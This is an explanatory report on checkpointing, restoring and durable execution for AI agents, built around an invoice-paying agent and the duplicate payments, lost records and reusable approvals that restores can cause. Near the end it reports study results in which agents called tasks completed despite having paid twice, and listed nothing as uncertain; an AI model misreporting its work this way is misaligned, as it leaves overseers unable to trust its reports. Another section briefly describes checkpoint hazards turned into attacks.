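The companies that make this software disagree about what to call it. LangChain's *Durable execution* says that anyone who uses LangGraph with a checkpointer already has durable execution. For the full benefit, it advises developers to make their workflows deterministic and put each action with side effects in a task, so that LangGraph can reuse the task's stored result.

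In *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, a post on Restate's blog, van Dongen (2026) argues that checkpointing covers only the recovery of completed work and leaves developers with 80 per cent of the difficult part. No measurement supports that figure. Restate sells the alternative, and the requirements van Dongen lists are all features of its product. Several of the objections can still be checked against other evidence.

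One objection is that a library stops when its process does, so something else has to notice the crash and restart the agent. Mastouri and colleagues' survey supports this, since most systems with background agents had no way to resume an interrupted run. The objection applies less to LangGraph's production server, where the same researchers saw interrupted runs resume without help. LangGraph 1.2 also lets a program ask a run to stop after its current step and save a checkpoint, which helps with planned updates. But a node still won't finish if it needs longer than the ten seconds Docker allows for shutdown by default.

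Van Dongen also argues that a system must prevent two processes from working on one session. Khan's concurrent approvals are an example of what happens when a system doesn't, and the best independent support for Restate's position.

A LangGraph interrupt waits indefinitely, so if the invoice agent is meant to give up after seven days, the developer needs a separate scheduler to wake it. Restate and Temporal have durable timers for this.

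Recording each call in a journal can reduce repeated work when a run resumes, but it doesn't eliminate it. Van Dongen describes a tool that calls an API, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, restoring a checkpoint from before the tool repeats the API call and the email, while a journal would let the tool continue with the database write. LangGraph's tasks are meant to record progress in the same detail, but in Khan's crash tests a completed task still ran again. Even with a journal, the email is sent twice if the process crashes after sending it but before recording it.

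Checkpoints also don't record the version of the application's code. Van Dongen gives the example of a fraud tool that changes its scale from 0–10 to 0–100 while an agent sleeps. A stored score of 10, the most suspicious value on the old scale, would then look harmless. Restate prevents this by keeping old runs on old code, but this has the same drawback as Temporal's pinning.

In *What are durable AI agents?*, Bhagwat describes how Mastra, the company he runs, saves and restores paused workflows. He suspended an order at its approval step, which produced a 1,059-byte snapshot. He then resumed it from a new instance that shared only the database file with the original. As in LangGraph, the suspended step runs again from its start. Bhagwat acknowledges that saved steps are only recovery points. A system still needs a way to detect failures and restart runs, and steps that charge a card need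 idempotency keys or similar protection.

Mastra is adding that missing part as a separate layer. Its *Durable agents* describes a beta feature that runs the agent loop inside a workflow and saves its state. A variant, described in *createInngestAgent()*, runs the loop on Inngest, an outside execution engine. Mastra recommends this variant when a run must survive a process restart. Vercel, a web hosting company, takes a similar approach. Its *WorkflowAgent* describes an agent that uses the same loop as the company's in-memory agent but adds saved state and approvals that survive between steps. Each tool call is a durable step, and the agent can wait hours or days for an approval.

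Developers can also keep LangGraph and run it on Temporal. The *LangGraph integration*, which is in pre-release, lets them run each node as either a Temporal activity or deterministic workflow code. A payment node would be an activity, which Temporal would retry as usual after a crash.

Khan ran the approval test on DBOS, the library that stores finished steps in a database. DBOS passed every check, including a deliberate fork with a different answer, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpointer to act on an approval. This is the main independent measurement of the slowdown from switching, which hardly matters when a supplier has already waited three days for payment.

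## Saving and restoring the agent's files and running processes

A coding agent fixes a bug and runs the tests, which pass. The harness saves the conversation to a database. Then the container fails, and its replacement starts from an image with the old files, which still have the bug. The harness loads the conversation, including the passing test results, and the agent publishes the unfixed code.

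The harness restored its own checkpoint correctly, but the conversation and the files now come from different moments. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) sorts checkpoints into three levels, each with a wider recovery boundary than the last. The recovery boundary is the line between the state a checkpoint restores and the state it leaves unchanged.

| Level | What it saves | What the coding agent could still be missing |
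|---|---|---|
| Framework state | The conversation and the position in the task | The fixed files |
| Workspace files | The agent's working directory, often with the conversation | A test server that was running in the background |
| Whole machine | Files, running programs and their memory | Nothing on the machine, but changes to outside services stay as they are |

LangGraph's checkpoints are at the first level. E2B, a cloud service that rents out sandboxes, works at the third level. To take a snapshot, it briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files and memory, and then resumes it. Several new sandboxes can start from one snapshot.

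Organisations that test AI models use the second level. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a testing framework called Inspect, which can save a checkpoint every few turns and continue from the latest one when a user retries a crashed test. METR, which also evaluates models, warns its users that storage grows with the number of test samples, the number of snapshots and the size of each snapshot. In *RippleCP* (2026), a checkpoint of a coding agent's files and transcript averaged about 14 MB after compression, so 1,000 samples with 20 snapshots each would take up about 280 GB. Creating a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7.

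### What a crash costs at each level

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) present their system of the same name, which saves an agent's files and processes when they change. They measured how often an agent can still finish its task after a restore. For each of three agents, they recorded 100 tasks that the agent had solved, then replayed the recordings with one crash at a random point.

| What the system restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
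|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Crab's checkpoints | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's main claim is that Crab raises recovery correctness from 8 to 100 per cent. The 8 per cent is the result for one agent, iFlow-cli, when the system restored only its conversation and not its files or processes. Restoring the files as well raised its score to 42 per cent, which is a fairer baseline for a company that already keeps its agents' files on a separate volume.

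Replay also makes the low figures lower than they would be with a live model. Recorded replies stay the same whatever state the machine is in, so a replay can't respond to a missing file by recreating it. In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, with only the conversation restored, 6 per cent of replays succeeded, compared with 28 per cent of runs with a live model. When files were restored too, 48 per cent of replays and 34 per cent of live runs succeeded. Wu and colleagues suggest that the live model detected that something was missing and made things worse by trying to repair it. But the gap is only seven tasks, so chance may explain some of it.

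How much an agent needs to restore depends on its work. In SWE-bench, the agent corrects a software project and is tested on the resulting code, so restoring its files is enough. Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on programs that have to keep running, such as a server the agent has started. The invoice agent is closer to the SWE-bench case, since nothing on its machine has to run while it waits for the manager.

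### How Crab chooses what to save

Saving the whole machine after every turn also gave 100 per cent recovery, but it doesn't scale well. Snapshots of the filesystem took at most 22 milliseconds in Wu and colleagues' tests, because ZFS, the storage system they used, records only what has changed. Saving the memory of running programs is much slower, taking 47 seconds when 64 sandboxes on one host each saved 1 GB at once.

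Most turns change nothing that needs saving, but the harness can't easily identify them from the agent's commands. About 60 per cent of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench recordings ran a shell command, and a command such as `python script.py` could print a number or start a database server. Crab therefore looks at what the command did to the operating system:

1. The agent finishes its tool calls and sends its next request to the model. A proxy between the two treats this request as the end of a turn and forwards it.
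2. While the model is working on its reply, Crab checks what has changed in the sandbox since the last checkpoint.
3. If files have changed, Crab takes a ZFS snapshot. If processes have changed, it writes their memory to disk with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves and restores running programs. If neither has changed, it saves nothing.
4. When the model's reply arrives, the proxy holds it back until the checkpoint is complete.

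Each turn starts only after the preceding state has been saved to storage. Saving usually adds no delay because the agent is waiting for the model anyway.

For the check in step 2, Crab uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The monitor records when a process in the sandbox creates, writes, renames or deletes a file. Crab also checks whether any process has started or ended, and reads the marks that the kernel puts on a block of memory when a program writes to it. It ignores short-lived processes that have already ended, because otherwise nearly every shell command would count as a change.

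Wu and colleagues labelled 2,063 turns by hand to test how well Crab detects changes. Crab missed none, but in 34 turns it reported a file change where there was none, which only causes an unnecessary snapshot. With Claude Code, 87 per cent of turns needed no checkpoint, 5 per cent needed only files and 8 per cent needed files and processes. Wu and colleagues say Crab cuts "checkpoint traffic" by up to 87 per cent. This figure matches the share of turns skipped, so it probably doesn't measure bytes.

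With 96 sandboxes on one host, a typical Claude Code task took 126 seconds without crashes or checkpoints. With one crash, it took 127 seconds using Crab, 201 seconds if the agent started over, and 476 seconds if the system saved everything after every turn.

Restoring is more complicated when the agent's own program runs inside the sandbox. The program's memory changes on every turn, so Crab leaves it out of the check to avoid constant memory dumps. After a crash, the agent may resume at turn 2 while its files are at turn 3. If turn 3 added a line to a file, repeating it would add the line a second time. Crab detects the repeated requests and answers them from its log, without running the actions again, until the agent has caught up. This is similar to Temporal's replay but requires no changes to the agent's code.

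When the agent runs outside the sandbox, a crash can interrupt a command. Crab restores the sandbox to the end of the previous turn and sends the command again. This is correct if the command only changes the sandbox, because the restore removes whatever the first attempt had done. If the first attempt had already sent an email, running the command again would send a second one.

Crab can also move an agent to another machine. In a test where the host was due to shut down with 60 seconds' notice, saving and restoring a sandbox took a median of 0.71 seconds. An agent could in principle sleep for three days this way and still have its background programs when it woke.

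### How DeltaBox makes each checkpoint small

Crab reduces the number of checkpoints, whereas *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of each one. It is designed mainly for agents that search by trying one correction, then going back and trying another. On average, each search in the paper saved 26 checkpoints and restored 28 times. Between steps, only about 12 per cent of the process memory and 0.005 per cent of the files changed.

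DeltaBox keeps the files in a stack of layers, which looks like one ordinary directory to the agent. Only the top layer is writable. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes that layer and puts an empty one on top. When the agent later edits a file, the changed blocks go into the new layer and the old version stays intact below, a technique called copy-on-write. To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox selects the layers that belonged to it. Linux has a layered filesystem, but its stack can't change while the agent has files open. DeltaBox uses a modified version that can, and switching layers takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

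DeltaBox saves the agent's memory in two forms at each checkpoint. It first copies the agent's process with the operating-system call `fork` and freezes the copy as a template. The copy shares its memory with the original, and the system duplicates a block of memory only when one of them changes it. In the background, DeltaBox uses CRIU to save to disk any memory that has changed since the last checkpoint. To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox normally makes a new copy of the template. If it has discarded the template to free memory, it rebuilds the process from the files on disk, which takes about 9 milliseconds.

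The files and the memory have to match, so DeltaBox saves both between the agent's actions. A checkpoint becomes available only once both parts are registered. After a restore, the agent gets its next command only when both are back in place.

Dong and colleagues replayed searches on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench and measured these average times:

| System | Saving | Restoring |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, using a template | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
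| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, another virtual-machine sandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Copied files, with all commands run again | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 s |

In full replays of 12 searches, DeltaBox's saving and restoring added 1 to 2 per cent to the time taken by model calls and actions, while E2B's added 64 to 86 per cent.

The comparison is more relevant to agents that are searching than to agents that are sleeping. E2B restores an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox's fast restore starts a process inside a machine that is already running. The fast restore uses templates held in that machine's memory, which disappear when the machine shuts down. For the three-day wait, the agent would have to be restored from the dump on disk, and the company would have to keep that disk. DeltaBox also can't use a template if the agent has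 other threads or child processes running at the checkpoint, so it restores such agents from the dump.

Keeping every template also uses a lot of memory. Usage grew by a factor of 4.7 within 28 checkpoints when DeltaBox deleted nothing. It stayed flat when DeltaBox deleted checkpoints that the search could no longer reach and took no checkpoints for commands that only read files. The layers save some disk writes by copying only the changed blocks, which reduced the data written per edit from about 320 KB to 174 KB for files of 128 to 256 KB.

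DeltaBox's checkpoints don't include files outside the task's repository, so restoring one could leave a changed system setting in place. The file layers passed all 61 of the researchers' correctness checks. These checks covered file operations but not whether an agent finishes its task after a crash, which Wu and colleagues did test.

### Rewinding the conversation together with the files

An agent can also use checkpoints to undo its own mistakes. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent can choose an earlier point in its run. The system then restores the conversation and workspace files from that point and adds a note the agent has written about what went wrong.

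One test of AgentRewind shows why rewinding can be better than carrying on. An agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. It repaired the library, but then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on couldn't recreate the originals exactly. Agents that started over got the files back but lost the repairs, and none of 26 attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and succeeded with the correct setting.

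Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks that they built from existing benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, success rose from 62.2 per cent when the agent could only carry on to 87.8 per cent with AgentRewind. They then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation stays as it is, files go back | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
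| Files stay as they are, conversation goes back | 43.9% |

The last version, which restores only part of the agent's state, did worse than an agent that never rewinds. Its files contain changes that its conversation doesn't mention, the reverse of the coding agent's problem at the start of this section.

The size of the gain depends on the tasks. MettleBench includes many operations that are hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's version history, which favours a system that can restore an earlier state. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers made, success rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. AgentRewind restores only the workspace directory, so it would not undo the agent's starting or stopping a server.

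### Changes outside the machine

Restoring a snapshot of a machine doesn't restore the state of the external services it has contacted. Suppose an agent corrects customer records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections. Restoring a checkpoint from before this work removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database.

Open network connections cause a related problem. A dump of a process can include its end of a connection, but the server at the other end keeps its own record and may have closed the connection long ago. DeltaBox avoids part of this problem by keeping connections to the model provider in a separate process that it does not checkpoint. After a restore, the agent can safely repeat a model call or package download. According to Dong and colleagues, an operation such as a database write needs either help from the remote service or another action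 that reverses it.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines machine snapshots with such reversing actions. It takes the snapshots with ZFS and CRIU, as Crab does. CRIU normally has to save all of a process's memory again after a restore. Planarian saves only the changes, which made the first checkpoint after a rollback 11 times as fast with 8 GB of memory in use.

For the remote part, the agent's requests go through a proxy. The working prototype handles databases. When the agent sends a command that changes a table, the proxy saves the old rows, runs the command and records the affected rows, all in a single transaction. To roll back, Planarian puts the old values back and deletes any added rows, starting with the latest change. It refuses to run commands that it can't reverse. In 50 database tasks, all this added 3 per cent to the completion time.

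Putting the old value back works only if nobody else has changed the same data in the meantime. If an accountant corrected a row after the agent changed it, restoring the old value would erase the correction. Many services also have no saved value to restore. The invoice agent could ask the supplier to return $500, but the supplier might refuse, and an email sent to the manager stays in the manager's inbox.

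After a rollback, Planarian keeps the conversation unchanged and adds a description of the restored state and of what happened the last time the agent continued from there. In the video game *Mario*, an agent that could roll back scored 15 times as high as one that ran without Planarian. But an agent that couldn't roll back also scored higher than that baseline when Planarian saved its game after every step, so rollback doesn't account for the whole gain.

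### When a fork or a merge is safe

A fork starts two or more branches from one checkpoint so that an agent can try alternatives side by side. A merge combines branches. DeltaBox can fork up to 64 copies of an agent in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and the copies can't change each other's files. Forked copies can still contact the same outside services, so Planarian blocks a forked copy from using its proxy if the remote service can undo changes but can't create a separate branch of its data.

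*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these operations a system should allow. Its example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. Then it restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L and merges that branch into its current run. The restored files have no record of the approval or the payment, so a system that relied on them could ask for approval again or pay supplier L as well.

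In their design, a trusted program checks every request for a fork, restore or merge against a record of the run. The record has to contain:

- the structure of the task and the results it still requires
- which tool calls refer to the same real action
- what the program has already authorised, and how far each call has got
- which rules apply to a call that is in progress when the operation happens

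The program lists every way the task could still finish within the rules, then removes any that could leave a required result impossible to reach. The remaining ways define what the agent may do next. If none remain, the program rejects the operation and gives a proof that no safe version exists. In the laptop purchase, a restored approval call reuses the first approval because both calls refer to the same purchase.

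Two plans can each be safe but impossible to combine. Suppose a company's normal rule for releasing software is to get approval and then deploy, while its emergency rule is to deploy and then file a report. A merged run has to keep both options open. The program rejects the merge because allowing deployment first would prevent the normal release from getting approval beforehand, while requiring approval first would block the emergency release.

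It also rejects a fork between the two suppliers if the school's rules forbid buying from one of them. It doesn't continue with only the permitted supplier, because that would change what the agent had asked for. An operation also can't drop a result that the task still requires unless whoever required it agrees.

Zheng and colleagues proved their results for a mathematical model, checked central parts with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and ran 19 tests of the checker. The guarantee assumes that every tool call goes through the trusted program, that the agent can't alter the record, and that the record links calls to actions correctly. If two calls for the same $500 payment had different action labels, the program could authorise both. As with Temporal's log, if a crash happens before the program records the bank's reply, the record can't show whether the money has moved.

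## Why a restored agent may pay the same invoice twice

Suppose that in the invoice agent's latest checkpoint, the manager has approved the $500 and the payment comes next.

1. The harness sends the payment request.
2. The bank moves $500 to the supplier and replies.
3. The harness's server fails before the harness saves the reply.
4. A new process loads the checkpoint, in which the invoice is approved but unpaid.
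5. The agent pays, and the supplier now has $1,000.

The restore worked, since the agent got back exactly the state it had saved. But the checkpoint didn't include the bank's accounts, so the restore left them unchanged.

Elnozahy and colleagues call this difficulty the "output commit problem". A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed out. So before a system sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails later. For the invoice agent, this means storing the approval and the model's request to pay before sending the payment request. Otherwise a crash could leave the company with a payment it can't explain from its records. As a result, each output has to wait for a write to storage.

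Following this rule gives the new process the reason for the payment, but not the information that the payment has already happened.

### Paying first or recording first

Changing the order of the two steps doesn't help:

| Order | What a crash in between leaves | What the restored agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record "paid" | A payment without a record | Pays again |
| Record "paid", then pay | A record without a payment | Files the receipt step as next, and the supplier gets nothing |

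According to *Principles for Inconsistency* (2009), programs typically save their own changes before taking real-world actions, because a failed database transaction doesn't undo those actions. This order avoids paying for a step that the database then cancels, but it risks leaving the supplier unpaid.

*Safe to Resume?* tests both orders on 96 small workflows that make a payment, send a message or change a resource. The researchers interrupted each workflow between the action and the record, then resumed it from its latest checkpoint. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. The researchers chose when each crash happened, so these figures don't measure how often a real crash would fall between the two steps.

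The risk of paying twice depends mostly on the length of the gap between the money moving and the harness saving the bank's reply. Suppose the invoice agent works for two minutes and crashes at a random moment during that time. If the harness saves the reply a tenth of a second after the money moves, the chance that the crash falls in the gap is about 0.08 per cent. If the same step spends another 20 seconds fetching a receipt before the harness saves anything, the chance is about 17 per cent. Giving the payment its own step therefore greatly reduces the risk, but some gap always remains.

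### A reference number that the model makes up again

With an idempotency key, the bank can recognise the second request as a repeat, but only if the restored agent sends the same key.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 using a random reference number written by the model. After a crash, the framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model then writes a new reference number, the bank finds no match and processes a second transfer, and the recipient gets $1,000 in total. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because the references differ.

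The usual protections against repeats assume that a caller will send the same request again. A language model may not do so even at temperature zero, a setting that makes it choose the most likely next token, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. The key therefore shouldn't depend on anything the model writes after the checkpoint:

| Where the key comes from | Key after the restore | Result at a bank that checks keys |
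|---|---|---|
| The model writes it after the checkpoint | Different | A second payment |
| The harness creates it and stores it before the call | The same | The bank returns the first result |
| The harness computes it from the invoice number and the approval's ID | The same | The bank returns the first result |

A key computed from the whole request would be less safe, because the model might reword the payment description, which would change the key. Temporal's replay avoids this problem if the model's reply is already in the log, but a reset to a point before that reply brings it back.

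Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on an openly available model, Qwen3-32B. The simulated bank rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore. With so few trials, the true rate of duplicate payment after a restore could be as low as 69 per cent (the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). An agent that is never restored has no reason to pay again, so the test shows that restoring caused the duplicates, but not that a stored key would have prevented them.

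*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) provides better evidence on keys. Li tested nine recent models on simulated services whose requests sometimes timed out. In one part of the study, which used four of the models, every service accepted keys. Agents resent a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, and none led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to duplicates. Most of the other duplicates came from 56 cases in which the first attempt had no key.

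The models in this experiment rarely changed a key, probably because they still had the first attempt in their conversation. An agent restored to a point before it wrote the key would not have that key to copy.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for reports of repeated actions in 12 agent frameworks and found at least one for each, about 45 in total. In these reports, CrewAI resent emails, and n8n, a workflow tool, charged customers again after a retry. None of the frameworks ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once. Popular frameworks attract more reports, so the counts don't measure failure rates. Some of the problems also don't involve restoring a checkpoint. In one voice framework, for example, tools ran twice because the framework had started preparing a reply early.

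### Approvals that become usable again

A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose the manager's approval is a digital token that is valid for one payment. The agent pays, then is restored to a checkpoint saved just after the approval. Its state again contains the token, which appears unused, and its conversation history has no record of the payment.

The service that receives the token determines whether it works again. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both of two attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. The first result follows from the service's design, so it doesn't rest on two attempts alone. Using a token doesn't invalidate its signature, and the service checked nothing else.

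The list of used approvals has to be stored where a restore can't roll it back. Users of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and tokens, reported that a single-use token reappeared after they restored a snapshot of Vault's database. The service should also use one transaction to make the payment and mark the approval as used. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave the approval used but the supplier unpaid.

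An approval should also name the invoice, the amount and the recipient. If it only permits "one payment", the agent could pay for something the manager never considered, and an auditor would notice only by comparing the approvals with the payments.

The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose is a proxy between the agent and its tools. It would log each irreversible call and, after a restore, have a second language model compare any new call with the log:

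- If the new call means the same as an old one, the proxy returns the old result without running the call.
- If it differs in substance, such as the recipient, the proxy blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch.
- If it reuses a spent approval, the proxy warns the agent first.

They haven't implemented this, so there is no evidence on how well it would work. The second model could misjudge a call, for example by mistaking two monthly $500 invoices from one supplier for one invoice paid twice. The proxy would also have the same gap between paying and recording that the harness has.

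### What else can go wrong after a restore

*Safe to Resume?* lists duplicate payments as one of five types of failure. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each execution.

| Type of failure | What it could mean for the invoice agent | Executions affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a PDF, but the PDF is gone and it downloads a different version | 1,166 (67.2%) |
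| The saved parts come from different moments | The check was on a corrected spreadsheet, and the restore brings back the uncorrected one | 489 (28.2%) |
| The outside world has changed | The supplier has closed the bank account in the agent's notes | 198 (11.4%) |
| A repeated step gives a different result | The model finds the invoice suspicious the first time and acceptable the second | 1,174 (67.7%) |
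| An outside effect has lost its record | The bank has paid, but the agent's state shows no payment | 40 (2.3%) |

The study counts something as "security-relevant" if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. An agent that solves a programming exercise differently after a restore can therefore count as a security failure even if nobody could gain anything from it. The high percentages are rates of hazards, so they don't mean that attackers could exploit two-thirds of agents. Whether a hazard is exploitable depends on the application and on what an attacker controls. The study also turned a sample of 30 findings into attacks, and all 30 worked, but it assumed that the agent was following instructions from an attacker.

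The 2.3 per cent rate for lost records, by contrast, could be much higher for an invoice agent. Most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated households and had few lasting effects on outside services, whereas an invoice agent has such an effect every time it succeeds. When the researchers checked the results by hand, they also found that the detection software had missed about one in ten cases of lost records, which suggests a true count of about 44.

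The failures varied with the type of checkpoint. E2B, which takes snapshots of whole machines, had neither of the first two failures. Hermes and Cline, two agents that checkpoint project files, combined parts from different moments in about 70 per cent of executions. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately, for example. But even with E2B, a repeated step gave a different result in half the executions, and the outside world had changed in 16 per cent. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the systems made checkpoints at different times and the researchers chose E2B's schedule themselves.

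Repeating a step can also weaken a check. Suppose the model misses a false invoice one time in ten, and each restore makes it check again without a record of the earlier result. After two restores, the chance that at least one of the three checks lets the invoice through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Saving the first rejection before doing anything else would prevent a later check from overturning it.

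### Assumptions that are no longer true

A restored agent acts on old beliefs in the present world. In an example from *Safe to Resume?*, an agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of the employees then leaves the company. If the agent is later restored from its checkpoint, it may send that person the next document.

A long sleep has a similar effect even without a crash, so LangChain advises having agents reread prices and policies when they wake. A restore can leave the agent with even older information, since the checkpoint may date from well before the sleep.

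Vague wording makes the problem harder to detect. The researchers found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on context, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the invoice agent's notes read "pay to the current account today", both "current" and "today" may refer to something else after a restore. The researchers recommend saving specific values instead. A saved account number can also go out of date, but the harness can compare it with the supplier's present number before paying.

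### How far idempotency keys help

Sending a key has no effect if the receiving service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 workflows in which a service carried out an action but its reply got lost. When the harness sent the request again, 53 per cent of trials ended with a duplicate. Attaching a key to every request lowered this only to 45 per cent, because just three of the 12 services checked keys. Those three had no duplicates. The main study used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but a better model couldn't have made the other nine services check keys.

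Li found a similar gap in a benchmark modelled on common services, where only two of 11 types of non-repeatable request accepted keys. When Li made all of them accept keys and changed nothing else, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. A payment service's operator can therefore prevent more duplicates than the developer of an agent that uses the service.

Services also don't keep keys forever. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its payment API may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for its billing API. Suppose the invoice agent pays on Monday, crashes before saving the reply, and nobody restarts it until Thursday. Its stored key is still correct, but the service may have deleted its own record of that key and treat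 the retry as a new payment.

Stripe also compares the details of a repeated request with the original and returns an error if they differ. If a restored agent adds a $5 late fee and reuses the old key, the supplier doesn't get a second payment, but the harness has to handle the error without creating a new key, because a new key would remove the protection against paying twice.

### Recording the intention and asking the bank

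Before sending the request, the harness can also record that it is about to pay, like the "paying" status in the Cloudflare example. This record is true wherever the crash happens, unlike a "paid" record. If a new process finds this record without a result, the harness can check with the bank whether the payment went through.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what each part of this method contributes. The full version recorded each action, used keys and, after a crash, queried the service to find out what had happened. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. When Xu removed only the queries, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the harness couldn't tell whether the action had happened. In that situation, the invoice agent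 would already have paid the supplier but wouldn't know whether to file the receipt or send the payment.

A harness that keeps a journal can still cause duplicates if it guesses whether a request went through. Sah and colleagues tested one method that kept a journal but couldn't query the services or reverse their actions. It fell back on resending requests, and 52 per cent of trials ended with a duplicate, almost as many as with no journal.

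Xu's full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which hardly matters for an agent that pays a few invoices a day. It also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The study is a preprint by one author, who also built the simulated service, and it reuses 24 constructed cases. Its clean results therefore show that the method can work under favourable conditions.

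Checking with the bank before resending a payment request doesn't prevent a double payment if the first request is delayed rather than lost. The bank correctly reports that it has no such payment, so the agent pays again, and then the first request arrives. In Li's tests, six leading models duplicated a request in 0.5 per cent of runs when only the reply was lost, because they usually checked before resending. When the request arrived late, they duplicated it in 56 per cent of runs.

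Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this. Suppose a service doesn't accept keys, and new payments appear in its records after a delay *λ*. If a request is lost, the agent can finish its task only by sending another, and suppose it always finishes within a time *T* after the timeout. If the original request is instead delayed and takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, the agent observes exactly what it would if the request had been lost, up to the moment when it resends. It therefore resends, and the supplier is paid twice.

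If the bank guarantees that no request takes effect more than *Δ* after the timeout, the agent can wait for *Δ* + *λ* and then check safely. In Li's test, when requests took effect after 90 seconds, agents that assumed a limit of 120 seconds produced exactly one effect in 99 per cent of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even agents that assumed a limit of one hour did so in only 84 per cent of runs, compared with 92 per cent when the services accepted keys and the agents did not wait.

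Waiting is easier for an agent that can sleep. The invoice agent could set a timer, stop, and ask the bank the next morning, by which time even Li's slowest requests would have arrived. But the bank still has to state a limit, and according to Li, few services do.

If the network delivers one request twice, the agent receives a success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate. The leading models caused duplicates in 74 per cent of runs in this situation, and only a key on the first request can prevent them.

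For the invoice agent, the harness could combine these methods as follows:

| What the harness finds after a restore | What it can do |
|---|---|
| No record of an intended payment | Check that the approval is still valid, store a key and pay |
| An intended payment without a result, and the bank still keeps the key | Send the same request with the same key |
| An intended payment without a result, and the key may have expired | Wait until the bank's time limit has passed, then search for the payment by invoice number |
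| The bank can't be searched or gives no time limit | Ask a person |
| A saved result | File the receipt |

The first row is safe only if the restore doesn't remove the record, so the record should be in a separate database, outside the checkpoint.

### Refunds and other ways to make amends

If a duplicate has already happened, the agent may be able to compensate for it. In a saga, each step of a long task has a compensating action, such as refunding a payment or cancelling an order. If the task fails partway, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps. Sah and colleagues trace sagas to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem.

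The agent can ask for a refund only if it has found the extra payment, and a restore may have erased that payment's reference number. Ding and colleagues recommend keeping every payment traceable to its approval. A company that later finds an approval was wrong can then list the payments that depended on it.

Even if the supplier agrees to a refund, the agent might crash while requesting it and then request it again, so refunds need their own keys and records. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. That is reasonable, since a small business would briefly have $500 less in its account.

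### When a person should decide

Asking a person can be safer than relying on an incomplete check. In Li's tests, leading models duplicated 28 to 31 per cent of unprotected requests when they could look up the result. When they couldn't, they duplicated only 13 per cent, and asked a human operator in 87 per cent of the affected runs. But the simulated operator could see what had happened and answered within 15 minutes. A manager who has only the same bank statement as the agent could make the same mistake.

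Safety software can also discourage an agent from asking the operator. Li added a program that told the model it would check before letting an identical request through. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3 per cent of runs, down from 12. Its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent because the program couldn't detect delayed requests either.

A reviewer also can't rely on the agent's own report. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of those runs, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain. The company's accountant should instead get a list from the harness's records of intended payments that have no saved result, and compare it with the bank statement.

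## OpenClaw and the risks of an assistant that wakes itself and remembers

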